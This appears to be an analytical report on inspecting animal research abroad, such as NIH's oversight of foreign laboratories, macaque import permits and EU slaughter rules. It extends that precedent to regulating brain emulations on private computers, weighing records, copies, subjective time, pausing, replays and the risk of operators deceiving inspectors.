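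OLAW had not visited any foreign laboratories since its programme began in 1985. Its officials said that travel was expensive, that most NIH-funded projects are in the United States, and that Congress had preferred committees inside institutions to "intrusive Federal inspections". The last is a poor reason for not inspecting foreign grant holders, because Congress was describing a system in which every institution has an animal care committee, and NIH does not require foreign grant holders to have one.

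Private accreditors provided some of the missing oversight. NIH money went to 112 foreign institutions in 2021. All 22 in Canada held certificates from the Canadian Council on Animal Care, but only 18 of the other 90 reported AAALAC accreditation. The remaining 72 had neither, although government inspectors will have visited some of them, particularly in Europe.

For work already under way, NIH relied on yearly progress reports from the grant holders and did not verify them. These reports have the same weaknesses as self-reporting within one country, and in a country with weak laws there may also be no local inspector to contradict them.

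OLAW could show GAO only four allegations of noncompliance at foreign laboratories from 2019 to 2021, and none involved NIH money. In one, a facility in Thailand reported that it had accidentally given four primates quinine, killing three. In another, a third party alleged that a Canadian facility had improperly given monkeys potassium cyanide. OLAW did not investigate because the events were more than three years old.

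It is hard to believe that nothing reportable happened on any NIH-funded project abroad in three years. Britain's regulator, which oversees 134 establishments, closed 146 confirmed cases in 2024. Many were minor, whereas foreign laboratories have to tell OLAW only about serious problems in the work it oversees. That difference could explain a much lower number of reports from abroad, but probably not their complete absence.

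### What has changed since 2023

GAO recommended that NIH verify the yearly reports, for example through site visits. OLAW responded with virtual visits, which include a review of the progress reports. It had completed two abroad by July 2025 and planned three for that year, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. The two visits produced recommendations for the laboratories, but during a remote visit the laboratory decides where to point the camera. Two visits also give little assurance about 112 institutions, and at three a year OLAW would need about 37 years to visit them all.

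NIH announced a larger change in May 2025, when it said it would stop letting American grant holders pass money to foreign partners through subawards. For applications due since 25 January 2026, each foreign partner has needed a separate part of the application (NIH, 2025). If the project is funded, the partner gets its own award, which creates a direct legal relationship with NIH, according to the agency's *Submitting Applications with International Collaborations* (2026). NIH gave financial transparency, oversight and national security as its reasons.

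The new structure should help NIH identify the foreign laboratories it funds. It previously lacked complete data on which foreign sites its American grant holders were paying. NIH can also now stop funding one laboratory without affecting the rest of a project. But the change may weaken oversight of the animals. Under the rules GAO described, an American committee is responsible for a foreign laboratory only when an American institution holds the award. The Peruvian laboratory that used to be paid through a university might now count as a foreign recipient, in which case no American committee would be responsible for it. NIH could prevent this by writing the committee's role into the terms of each linked award.

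An earlier reform could be weakened in the same way, because NIH wrote it for subawards, which the agency is now replacing. Since January 2024, according to GAO, subaward agreements have had to guarantee access to the foreign partner's laboratory notebooks and data at least once a year. An animal care committee could use those notebooks to check whether researchers had used more animals than it approved.

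Researchers will find it difficult to keep foreign animal work entirely out of the new system. NIH guidance from May 2026, which Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* summarises, gives animal research at a foreign site as an example of a "foreign component". OLAW is also asking institutions with assurances whether they could report animal numbers every year, by species and pain category, for publication. Foreign laboratories hold assurances too, but it is unclear whether the proposal would cover them.

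A bill in Congress, the WATCH Act, would go much further and require quarterly inspections of foreign animal laboratories that NIH funds, according to Congress.wiki's *WATCH Act*. For the 112 institutions of 2021, that would mean 448 inspections a year, more than a third as many as APHIS makes at all American research facilities. A smaller first step would be to require consent to surprise visits in every foreign assurance and visit each laboratory once during the assurance's five-year term, which would take about 22 visits a year.

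### Were the monkeys born in captivity?

Import controls give a government more direct power, because its officers can stop the animals at the airport. It is much harder for them to find out where the animals came from.

Drug companies test many of their products on long-tailed macaques, which are native to Southeast Asia. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, allows a country to export these monkeys with a permit that states whether they were caught in the wild or bred in captivity. Trapping frightens and injures monkeys and can empty a forest of them, but it can be quicker and cheaper than breeding, so exporters have a reason to pass off wild monkeys as captive-bred. An American officer inspecting a shipment cannot easily tell the difference.

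In November 2022, federal prosecutors in Miami announced smuggling and conspiracy charges against eight people, alleging that wild Cambodian macaques had entered the United States with false permits. Two were officials of Cambodia's Forestry Administration, and the other six were connected with Vanny, a Hong Kong-based group that supplied monkeys from Cambodia. Agents arrested one of the officials, Masphal Kry, in New York while he was on his way to a CITES meeting. A jury acquitted him in March 2024. The other seven were outside the United States and had not been tried by then.

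Prosecutors failed to prove Kry's guilt, but his acquittal did not establish that the permits were accurate. The charges against the other seven remained allegations. There might have been no trial if Kry had not travelled through New York.

Importing countries could check the permits without waiting for a prosecution. A farm with 2,000 breeding females, each raising one infant every two years, can supply about 1,000 captive-bred monkeys a year. If it exports 3,000 every year, most of them must come from somewhere else. This check requires an accurate count of the females, so someone has to visit the farm. DNA tests could also compare imported monkeys with their supposed parents, if the farm provides samples from its breeding stock.

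In December 2025 the US health secretary indicated interest in ending imports of research monkeys, according to NAVS's *Progress Report* (2026). A ban would remove the need to check permits, but a foreign farm that no longer sold to Americans would have no reason to admit American inspectors, and companies could respond by testing their drugs in the countries where the monkeys are.

### Meat from foreign slaughterhouses

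The European Union's 2009 regulation on killing animals applies to imported meat as well as to slaughterhouses in the EU. The meat's health certificate must state that the animals were killed under requirements "at least equivalent" to the EU's. A foreign slaughterhouse can therefore use different procedures if they protect the animals at least as well.

An official veterinarian in the exporting country signs the certificate. European Commission auditors examine that country's control system and visit some of its plants, and the EU can stop accepting meat from a plant or country that fails. At the border, officials check the papers and may examine the meat, but they cannot tell from a frozen joint of beef whether the first stun worked.

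The arrangement therefore depends on the foreign veterinarian, whom the auditors see only occasionally and by appointment. T&S Abattoir kept breaking welfare rules with an official veterinarian on site, so a foreign veterinarian could sign a certificate in good faith and still be wrong. The Commission could ask exporting plants to record stunning on video and send its auditors randomly chosen hours of the footage, which would cost far less than more travel.

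The equivalence rule also covers only slaughter. EU farmers have not been allowed to keep hens in barren battery cages since 2012, but the EU has no general rule that imported eggs must come from hens kept to the same standard.

### Do strict rules drive animal work abroad?

Farmers and research bodies often warn that strict rules will send animal work to countries that treat animals worse, and campaigners make a similar argument when they call for import bans. Both groups have a stake in whether this is true. Showing that a rule sent work abroad requires evidence that the same work appeared elsewhere because of the rule. A fall in production at home isn't enough, because production can also fall when demand drops or disease spreads.

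The best evidence on eggs comes from trade between American states. From January 2015, California required more space for laying hens, including hens in other states whose whole eggs were sold in California. *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California* (Mullally and Lusk, 2018) estimated that by mid-2016 the state had about a third fewer hens than it would have had without the rules, so Californian farmers had good reason to worry. But the out-of-state farms that replaced them had to meet the same space requirement, so producers could not escape it by moving. If a country regulates its own farms but not imports, producers can escape its standard by moving abroad, although tariffs and transport costs may keep some foreign eggs out.

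The evidence for primate research is mostly anecdotal. The best-known example is the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, who announced in 2020 that he was moving from the Max Planck Society in Germany to a new primate research centre in Shanghai. He had faced years of protest after an activist secretly filmed in his laboratory, and he felt that his employer had not supported him. China was also attractive for its supply of monkeys and its research funding. His move is evidence that hostility can drive a scientist abroad, but much weaker evidence that inspection can.

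NIH money does not appear to be flowing towards countries with weak rules. GAO cites academic studies which found that Canada, Europe and Australia monitor laboratory animals more closely than countries in Africa and Latin America generally do. By GAO's country figures, Africa and Latin America received about $28 million of the $2.2 billion in NIH money, or 1.3 percent, and China received less than 0.2 percent. Some of that money pays for research on local diseases, which has to happen there anyway.

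These totals leave out the money American institutions passed on to foreign laboratories, the arrangement through which a researcher could most easily have moved a painful experiment abroad. The new direct awards should make that money visible. NIH has also adopted the principle that research abroad needs a clear scientific reason not to be done in the United States. If reviewers apply it strictly, a researcher could not move a project just to avoid inspection.

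Neither measure applies to drug companies that pay for their own tests, and these companies may have the most to gain from moving tests abroad. Medicines regulators could find out how much testing they move, because companies already submit animal test results when they apply to sell a drug. If a regulator published the country and species for each study, researchers could see whether primate tests moved abroad after a country tightened its rules.

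## What would an inspector of emulated minds on private computers need?

An inspector of emulated minds would need a list of the computers that run them, a legal right to examine what those computers have done, and records that the operator cannot rewrite. The list would be the hardest to get, because even a foreign monkey farm has a fixed location, while an emulated mouse could probably run on one rented server that looks like any other. Nobody has built such a mouse yet, but hobbyists already run simplified fly brains at home.

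### How far emulation has come

To emulate a brain, researchers first need a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome. They make one by cutting a dead brain into very thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing every neuron from slice to slice. The table shows how far this work had come by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring map | Computer models |
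|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, about ten datasets | Simulated worms reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete for one male's brain and nerve cord and one female's brain | Whole-brain models predict some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | Models of particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
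| Human | About a cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Human-sized test runs with simplified neurons |

On 3 September 2026, Google and a group of British and American researchers released the map of the male fruit fly's neurons for anyone to download, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026). It covers 166,691 neurons and took 18 years to make. Within three days, the software engineer Alex Wormuth had connected it to the video game Doom. When an enemy shoots the virtual fly, the program stimulates dopamine neurons as a learning signal. Wormuth then gave a second virtual fly $100 to trade bitcoin, and each loss activates two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli. The blogger Webb writes in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) that hundreds of similar projects soon followed, including one for an ordinary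 Mac. He thinks the flies are unlikely to be sentient but feels uneasy about them.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". It explains that a brain map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. A well-known fly model from 2024 fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying every connection count by the same constant. Many of the hobbyists' flies also depend heavily on extra training. The one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber learned a single track and hardly uses what it sees.

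In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have put a complete fly brain emulation into a simulated body. It published the code for its brain model, which comes from the 2024 work, but not for the new part that connects the brain to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Outsiders therefore could not check the claim properly. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which seems very optimistic because researchers have mapped so little of a mouse's brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

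### Sandberg's argument

Sandberg argues for caution because an animal's mind may depend only on the internal causal structure of its brain, in which case a faithful emulation would have the same mind and could suffer in the same ways. He recommends assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that researchers could avoid causing pain by giving virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model.

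The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, whom Chomanski cites, objects that consciousness may depend on how real neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that copies only the wiring and the spikes might behave like a mouse without feeling anything. This objection makes suffering less likely but does not defeat Sandberg's argument, which holds as long as suffering is a serious possibility.

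Deciding which models are too crude to matter is harder. Sandberg once realised that he was deleting a neural network by turning off his office computer. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was treading on, but that a complex enough network might deserve concern. By that standard, the case for concern about the hobbyists' flies is weak, because they copy a fly's wiring but leave out most of what makes it work.

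Treating emulations like the animals they copy would also reproduce the gaps in animal law. Neither the Animal Welfare Act nor the EU directive protects flies, so an emulated fly would get no protection. An emulated laboratory mouse would get some protection under the directive but none under the Act.

### What authors have proposed

Sandberg suggests strict privacy for emulations, perhaps with encryption or tamper-resistant hardware. He would also let emulated people own the machines they run on, or protect those machines by law, because they are in a sense the emulated people's bodies. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing such rules would be as self-interested as everyone else. He considers licensing the makers of emulations, monitoring them and punishing abuse, but he expects interest groups to capture the licensing body. He also cites studies in which child protection investigations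 had no effect on children's well-being. He would prefer to let emulated people buy protection from competing firms or choose which country's laws they live under.

Emulated animals could do neither, so Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would fill a gap, since the groups that challenged APHIS's partial laboratory inspections lost for lack of standing. But lawsuits need evidence, which campaigners often get from farms with hidden cameras. A camera in a server room would record nothing useful. Chomanski admits that plaintiffs would also profit from abuse, and suggests that insurers might help limit this problem.

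Neither author explains how an inspector would find a server or read its records, so those answers must be inferred from animal inspection and computer security.

### Finding the computers

Barns are hard to hide and American laboratories have to register, but a computer running an emulation gives few outward signs unless the emulation is very large. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The best single processors of 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory. The table roughly extends their estimate to flies and humans by assuming the same memory per neuron.

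| Emulation | Neurons | Memory | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 166,691 | 2.5–5 gigabytes | Part of one |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1–2 terabytes | 4–7 |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1,300–2,600 terabytes | 4,500–9,000 |

Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use might expose secret laboratories. This could work for the first human emulations, because their thousands of processors would each use a kilowatt or more and together draw several megawatts. It would not work for an emulated mouse, whose seven processors would use about as much power as an electric car charging at home.

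Brain scanning would be easier to regulate. Mapping a brain takes specialised microscopes and a lot of labour; checking the first complete map of a fly brain took 33 person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A government could license every laboratory that maps the brain of a protected species, much as it licenses breeders, and control who receives the data. But this control would fail after one leak, and the fly's map is already public. Gizmodo, reporting on a talk by Sandberg, warns that people could copy digital minds illegally.

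Tip-offs would help too, as complaints do on British farms. An emulation inspectorate could protect and reward engineers who report their employers, but a hobbyist working alone has no colleagues who could report him.

### Getting access

APHIS inspectors can walk in and look at the animals, but an inspector of emulated minds would see only racks of machines in a data centre. She would need the passwords and decryption keys, the program, the original brain scan, and a list of every other computer the operator owns or rents.

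Sandberg wants emulations encrypted to stop thieves from copying or altering them, but encryption would also stop an inspector from seeing what the operator does to them. One compromise is for a court to keep a spare key, split between two officials so that neither could use it alone. But if somebody stole both halves, every emulation protected by that key would be exposed.

The need for a warrant would mainly hinder inspections of unlicensed operators. American officials can inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, and a licence could include consent to visits. To search an unlicensed operator's home, they would generally need a warrant, which requires some evidence of what is happening on the computer inside. Even with a warrant, they might not get the password, because American courts disagree about when the state can force a suspect to reveal one.

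Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access. Eon may have good commercial reasons to keep its code from competitors, but an inspector can examine the code without publishing it. The Animal Welfare Act already forbids members of animal care committees from revealing a facility's trade secrets.

### What the records could show

An emulated mouse could have a complete record of a weekend when nobody was watching it, unlike a laboratory mouse. If the operator saves its state on Friday and records every later input, including any random numbers the program uses, an inspector could rerun the weekend and see exactly what happened in every simulated neuron. If the mouse can suffer, rerunning the weekend would repeat any suffering, so inspectors should rerun as little as possible.

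Saving one state a day would take 365 to 730 terabytes a year for a mouse, which would be expensive but possible for a company. For a fly, it would take less than two terabytes a year, which fits on a single disk.

The inspector would still have to interpret what she found. In the bitcoin project, she could count how often the program activated the two neurons for unpleasant stimuli, but she could not tell from the count whether anything felt bad. People who assess real mice struggle to tell mild suffering from moderate. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard test of how closely an emulation matches the animal.

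An inspector should also be suspicious if an operator claims to have removed an emulation's pain, because he may have removed only the squeaking and flinching that would reveal it. She would have to compare the running model with the original scan to tell the difference.

The bigger weakness is that the operator supplies the records, as laboratories do when they report on themselves. Slaughterhouses have lost footage that officials asked for, but an operator of emulations could mislead an inspector without losing or falsifying any records. It could emulate two mice, treat one well and hand over only that one's logs. The inspector therefore needs to know about everything that ran on the machines, including programs that the operator does not call emulations.

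### Can outsiders verify a large computation?

Researchers have studied this problem mostly to learn whether governments could enforce limits on training AI systems. Some of their proposals would help with inspecting emulations, but they work much better for large computations than for small ones.

Governments could make the owners of large data centres register. An American executive order of 2023, which the next administration revoked, required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The seven processors running an emulated mouse could perform about a thousandth of that. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many universities, film studios and small firms.

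Cloud companies could report who rents their machines, how many and for how long. They usually cannot tell what a customer is computing, and an emulated mouse brain would look much like a weather model to them. Suppose 50,000 customers rent enough processors to emulate a mouse brain and 50 of them are doing so. An inspectorate that checked 1,000 of these customers at random would expect to find one emulation. Cloud reports would be more useful for checking a licensed operator's list of machines.

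Tamper-evident records would make it harder to change the logs later. Each day the operator's software would compute a short fingerprint of the emulation's saved state and inputs and send it to the regulator. Changing even one number in the files would change the fingerprint. The inspector could pick a few days at random, ask for the files, check them against the fingerprints and rerun those days. If the operator had faked 30 days in a year, checking 12 days would give her about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one fake, and checking 36 would raise that to about 96 percent.

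An inspector can use fingerprints to detect changes to a record, but not to find a second emulated mouse on an undeclared machine. Some researchers would therefore build the record-keeping into the processors, so that owners could not turn it off. But existing processors lack this feature and will work for years. Emulating a mouse would take 13 to 25 of the older 80-gigabyte models, which a determined person could buy second-hand.

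States that refuse to cooperate are an even harder problem. A government can withhold grants or market access from foreign companies, as it can from foreign laboratories, but a hobbyist or a military programme may need neither. Customs officers can stop a smuggled macaque at an airport, but someone with a fast internet connection could send a saved mouse emulation abroad in two to five hours without any official noticing.

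### Punishing the operator without harming the mind

A company that works openly has a lot to lose if a regulator revokes its licence. American laboratories are registered rather than licensed, so their regulator has no licence to revoke. A law on emulations should therefore require a licence from the start, both for scanning a brain and for running the emulation.

Fines would have to be very large to deter people who don't expect to be caught. In the United States, the law should also let the regulator take its cases to a jury, because of the doubts *Jarkesy* raised.

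Seizure is the most difficult sanction to use well. Envigo's beagles stayed alive after the authorities removed them, but if police unplug a server, they erase everything in its working memory that the program has not saved. Officers should bring an engineer who can save the emulation's state before stopping it, and they should also take the operator's other copies.

Somebody must then decide whether to run the emulation again and who will pay for it. If each processor rents for $4 an hour, keeping one mouse running would cost between $140,000 and $245,000 a year. With emulated humans, the authorities may have no choice about paying. Sandberg argues, in a passage that BioEdge quotes, that if the law forbids doctors to withdraw life support from a biological patient, it should also forbid switching off that patient's emulation. Early scans may be faulty, so society could have to care for many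 brain-damaged emulations with no realistic hope of a cure.

A government could prepare for this by making operators deposit enough money for several years of care before licensing them. The deposit would also discourage people from starting an emulation they could not afford to keep running.

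## Where does the animal precedent fail for minds that can be copied and paused?

Animal inspection relies on animals staying in place and changing slowly. An inspector can count the rabbits in a room, and if one is thin today, it was probably losing weight last week. An inspector would learn little from visiting an emulation, because its operator could run a thousand copies for an afternoon, delete them all, and show her a healthy one that evening. She could learn far more from automatic records than anyone can learn about a real mouse, but some ways of checking those records might cause suffering.

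### What should an inspector count?

Laboratories report how many animals they use, committees approve how many they may use, and American fines can depend on the number of animals and days. Emulations have no stable number because they can be copied. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that a digital mind could duplicate itself as fast as a computer can copy its files, so a population could double within minutes or hours. If the population doubled every hour and had enough hardware, one emulated mouse would become 1,024 in ten hours.

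In the invented cases below, four operators put the same emulated mouse through painful experiments. A run lasts from when the operator starts a saved state until he stops or resets it. A subjective hour is an hour of the emulated brain's own activity, however long the computer takes to produce it. One copy running for a day or part of a day counts as one animal-day.

| What the operator does | Most copies at once | Runs | Animal-days | Subjective hours |
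|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one copy for 1,000 hours | 1 | 1 | 42 | 1,000 |
| Runs 1,000 copies for an hour, then deletes them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs one copy for an hour and resets it, 1,000 times in a row | 1 | 1,000 | 42 | 1,000 |
| Runs one copy for an hour at 1,000 times normal speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Suppose one operator keeps 1,000 copies of a mind in pain for a day, and another keeps a single copy in pain for a day but runs it 1,000 times as fast. The total hours of pain experienced are the same. If a regulator charged $14,575 per copy per day, the current American maximum per animal per day, the first operator would owe about $14.6 million and the second $14,575. Charging only by the number of copies would be no better, because it ignores how long each copy was in pain.

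Subjective hours are a fairer unit:

subjective hours = copies × hours running × speed

An inspector could read the subjective hours from the program's clock, because an emulation advances the brain in small steps of simulated time. She could also check them against the operator's bills. The economist Robin Hanson, cited in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), argues that doubling an emulation's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human brain's. All four operators would then pay for roughly the same amount of processor time, and one who declared only 100 subjective hours would have to explain how the rest of that time was used.

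Committees could also approve a number of subjective hours. Instead of 24 rabbits, a protocol might allow 500 hours, at most ten of them severe. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a standard of this kind, under which digital minds would spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time in a state better than neutral and none of it in a state far worse than neutral.

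The total hours of pain don't show how the pain is spread. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for blurring the difference between one individual with an enormous claim and many individuals whose claims add up. In the first row of the table, one mouse suffers for six weeks without a break, while in the second, a thousand mice suffer for an hour each. Most people would rather be one of the thousand. Operators should therefore also report the number of runs and the length of the longest run. Runs are close to the uses of animals that the EU already counts.

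### Does an identical copy feel a second pain?

Adding up hours across copies makes sense only if each copy has its own experiences. Suppose a company runs an emulated mouse on two machines in lockstep, so that one can take over if the other fails. When the mouse is in pain, there could be one experience of pain or two.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) argues that two identical brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. On the opposite view, Unification, there is only one experience, so copying a brain in agony would add no agony, and the pain would be no reason against making the copy. Unification also implies that if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, nobody could ever cause a new pain, because every possible brain state already exists somewhere by chance.

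Arnold Zuboff defends Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces one at a time until all the brain matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up at the other end of the table, though there was no moment at which you moved. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that two separate streams of experience could have existed throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours. Zuboff's puzzle is about personal identity and does not settle how many pains there are.

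Bostrom also proposes a test for when one computer has become two. He imagines splitting every wire lengthwise. The halves still act as one machine while current could cross between them, and they become two once insulation lets each half run independently on different inputs. An inspector could apply this test to the company's backup. If the second machine would run independently of the first when given different inputs, she should count two mice. Bostrom thinks that partly insulated machines could produce a fractional number of experiences, but a regulator probably doesn't need to solve that problem.

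### A yearly visit at 1,000 times normal speed

An emulation that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain lives through about 2.7 years every day. An inspector who came once a year would see it once in 1,000 years of its own time, and would have to come about every nine hours to see it once in each of those years. For the emulation, the hour that Crowe gave farms to let auditors in would last about 42 days, and the 328 days that APHIS was taking by 2014 to investigate a case and act on it would last almost 900 years.

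Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. The first emulations could just as well be slow. If an emulated mouse ran at a tenth of normal speed, a yearly visit would come every five weeks of its subjective time, which is more often than any laboratory mouse sees an inspector. The law should therefore measure deadlines and the intervals between checks in subjective time.

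This assumes that subjective time is what matters morally. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state this as a principle but do not argue for it. They ask how long an emulation should serve if a court sentences it to four years in prison. At 1,000 times normal speed, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen describes the intuition behind the principle. We naturally judge how well a life is going from the perspective of whoever is living it, so a pain that feels longer to them seems to matter more. Objectivists answer that ten minutes of pain by the clock is more pain than five, however fast the mind runs.

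The objectivist view is awkward for a regulator because an operator could rent more hardware, run the experiment faster and cut the recorded suffering by 99.9 percent, even though every simulated neuron would fire as many times as before.

Subjective time in this sense is also fairly easy to measure, because the program's clock tracks the emulated brain's basic operations. An inspector does not need to know how long an hour felt. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from the impression that time is dragging or flying. A stimulant may make someone's thoughts race, but it probably does not much change the speed of the brain's basic operations.

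### Swapped and restored minds

A farmer with a week's notice of an inspection can clean the pens but cannot cure a lame herd. The operator of an emulated mouse can remove the signs of neglect in the time it takes to load a file. He can pause the neglected mouse and start a well-kept copy, or restore the neglected one to a state saved before the neglect began. A restored mouse has no scars, weight loss or learned fear from the period of neglect, so the inspector loses her usual indirect evidence.

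Surprise visits lose most of their value if the operator can swap in a well-kept copy of a mind in less time than it takes to open the door. Repeat inspections by a second team have the same weakness. If the operator showed both teams the same well-kept copy, their findings would match perfectly, and the usual calculation, which uses the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many problems both missed, would estimate that they had missed none.

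*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary human emulation called Emma, whose makers often reset her to her most productive states. For many bureaucratic tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. An inspector who interviewed her then would find her rested and cheerful. One stage of her testing takes about ten million subjective years but just under two calendar years, so an inspector who visited once a year would miss almost all of it.

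An inspector of emulations therefore has to examine history rather than condition, including how long each copy ran and from which saved state.

### Does deletion or pausing do harm?

Animal law regulates how laboratories kill animals but generally lets them do it. Whether operators should be as free to delete emulations depends on what makes death bad.

Live Science reports Sandberg's view that death is usually bad for several connected reasons: it may involve suffering, and it irreversibly ends experience and identity. If an emulation were destroyed and restored from a backup, it would lose only its memories since the backup. Sandberg thinks this "partial death" does not seem as bad. MercatorNet asks whether an emulation is really dead if identical copies remain, and whether deleting copy after copy would still be disrespectful.

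Bradley and Saad judge deletion more harshly. They allow that a person might survive losing some memories, but they think Emma's makers destroy many distinct people when they delete whole copies of her. The makers could plead self-defence, since a badly behaved emulation might be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the deleted copies posed no threat and that the makers created the danger themselves. The makers could also say that deletion spared those copies a miserable existence, but they would then be admitting that they had mistreated Emma in other ways.

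Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. They also distinguish two views of why death is bad. If death is bad only because of the life it takes away, deleting a mind and immediately running another in its place replaces one future with another. If death is bad in itself, 1,000 one-hour lives are much worse than one life of 1,000 hours, because they contain 1,000 deaths.

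A regulator could reasonably treat deleting an emulated mouse like painlessly killing a real one, allowing it but requiring a record. Emulated people need more protection, which could take a form Bostrom and Shulman suggest for today's most advanced AI systems. They would like developers to store the final state of every copy, or at least enough information to recreate it exactly, and think that spending about 0.1 percent of running costs on this might be reasonable. For the thousand one-hour mice, storing every final state would take 1,000 to 2,000 terabytes, while storing the shared starting state, the inputs and the random numbers would take little more than one or two. Deletion would then be closer to a long pause, and the inspector would have a history to examine.

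A short pause is probably harmless to an emulation. *Killed by bad philosophy* describes an operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to 10°C, which stops all communication between neurons, and revive the patient after about an hour. If the patient loses only that hour, an emulation should lose no more from a short pause. A ten-year pause would be different for an emulated human, because friends and family would have moved on. A pause that nobody ever ends is no better than deletion.

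Pausing would also give inspectors a better emergency power than they have in animal laboratories. APHIS inspectors can rarely take a monkey out of an experiment, and doing so can ruin the results. An inspector could pause an emulation at once, without losing data, while the two sides argued about whether it was suffering.

### Monitoring instead of visiting

A monitor built into the program could continuously log the number of copies running, their speed and the activity of their simulated pain circuits. No inspectorate could watch a real mouse so closely. If each of an emulated mouse's 70 million neurons fired once a second on average, and each firing took five bytes to store, a complete record would take up about 30 terabytes per subjective day. Recording only the 1 percent of neurons most involved in pain would take 0.3 terabytes.

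The monitoring program would have to act without waiting for a person. If the emulation ran at 1,000 times normal speed, an official who took ten minutes to answer an alarm would leave the mouse in pain for a subjective week. The program should pause the emulation before alerting the official. A false alarm would briefly delay the operator's work and have almost no effect on the mouse, so the regulator could set the alarm threshold low.

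Emulated humans may object to being watched. Bradley and Saad count constant surveillance among the wrongs done to Emma, the emulated human in their example, and they do not think her consent would excuse it if her makers had shaped her to consent. A monitor that recorded only her pain, running speed and copying would intrude much less than one that recorded her thoughts, but it would miss humiliation, loneliness and overwork.

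### Does a replay repeat the suffering?

Replaying part of an emulation's life to find out how much it suffered may be equivalent to beating a dog again to find out how much the first beating hurt, which nobody would let an inspector do. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. On the opposing view, called Unification, the replay would add nothing because the same experience has already occurred. Bostrom's arguments against Unification are strong enough that regulators should assume that replaying suffering causes more of it.

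Sandberg's suggestion of virtual painkillers would not help here. A painkiller changes what the simulated neurons do, so the replay would no longer match the record and could not prove what had happened.

A safer option is for the inspector to read recorded activity without running the emulation. By Bostrom's reasoning about split computers, a recording is probably not a second mind, because changing one moment of it would not change the next. But the operator could have falsified the recording. To test it, the inspector could rerun a few thousand neurons, feed them the recorded signals from the rest of the brain, and see whether they fire as the record shows. Bostrom argues that a duplicated part has its own experience only if it would produce experience by itself. Nobody knows how large such a part must be, but rerunning a few thousand neurons out of 70 million seems safe.

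Full replays would still be worthwhile in some serious cases. Suppose a replay would repeat one hour of severe pain, but confirming the inspector's suspicion would stop the operator from causing 100 more such hours. The replay would then reduce expected suffering if the chance of confirmation was above 1 percent. Some people will object that an official should not deliberately hurt one mouse to spare others, which is also a common objection to animal experiments.

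An inspector who takes a copy of an emulated mouse for examination becomes responsible for it. She can study the copy as a file while it is paused, but once she runs it, she has another mouse to look after and eventually delete or store.

The same issue arises if the inspector is digital. Bostrom and Shulman, citing Hanson among others, suggest that a digital mind could search a private computer with full access, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. This would protect trade secrets and private lives, but a court would have no evidence to examine beyond the verdict. The inspector's memories would also be routinely erased, which resembles what happens to Emma, although the inspector could agree to this before taking the job.

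### Could an emulation complain?

An emulated human, unlike an emulated mouse, could tell an inspector how the operator treats her. Her testimony might be as useful as complaints are on British farms, but it would be easy to corrupt.

An operator could edit a mind before an inspector questions it. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers have an obvious reason to give her a selfless, hard-working character, and might make sure she tells anyone who asks how happy she is to be filing taxes. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect a digital mind if somebody has engineered that consent. They also note that exact copies would let people experiment to find a mind's psychological weaknesses. An operator could put an inspector's likely questions to 1,000 copies and present the one with the best answers.

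An honest emulation might also doubt that the inspector was real. Emma's makers often trick her into thinking she has escaped, and if she then makes choices they dislike, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. An emulation that suspected such a test would be wise to say everything was fine. The blog Cold Takes warns that digital people without protected rights could face "scary levels of control", because whoever runs their virtual surroundings decides everything they experience.

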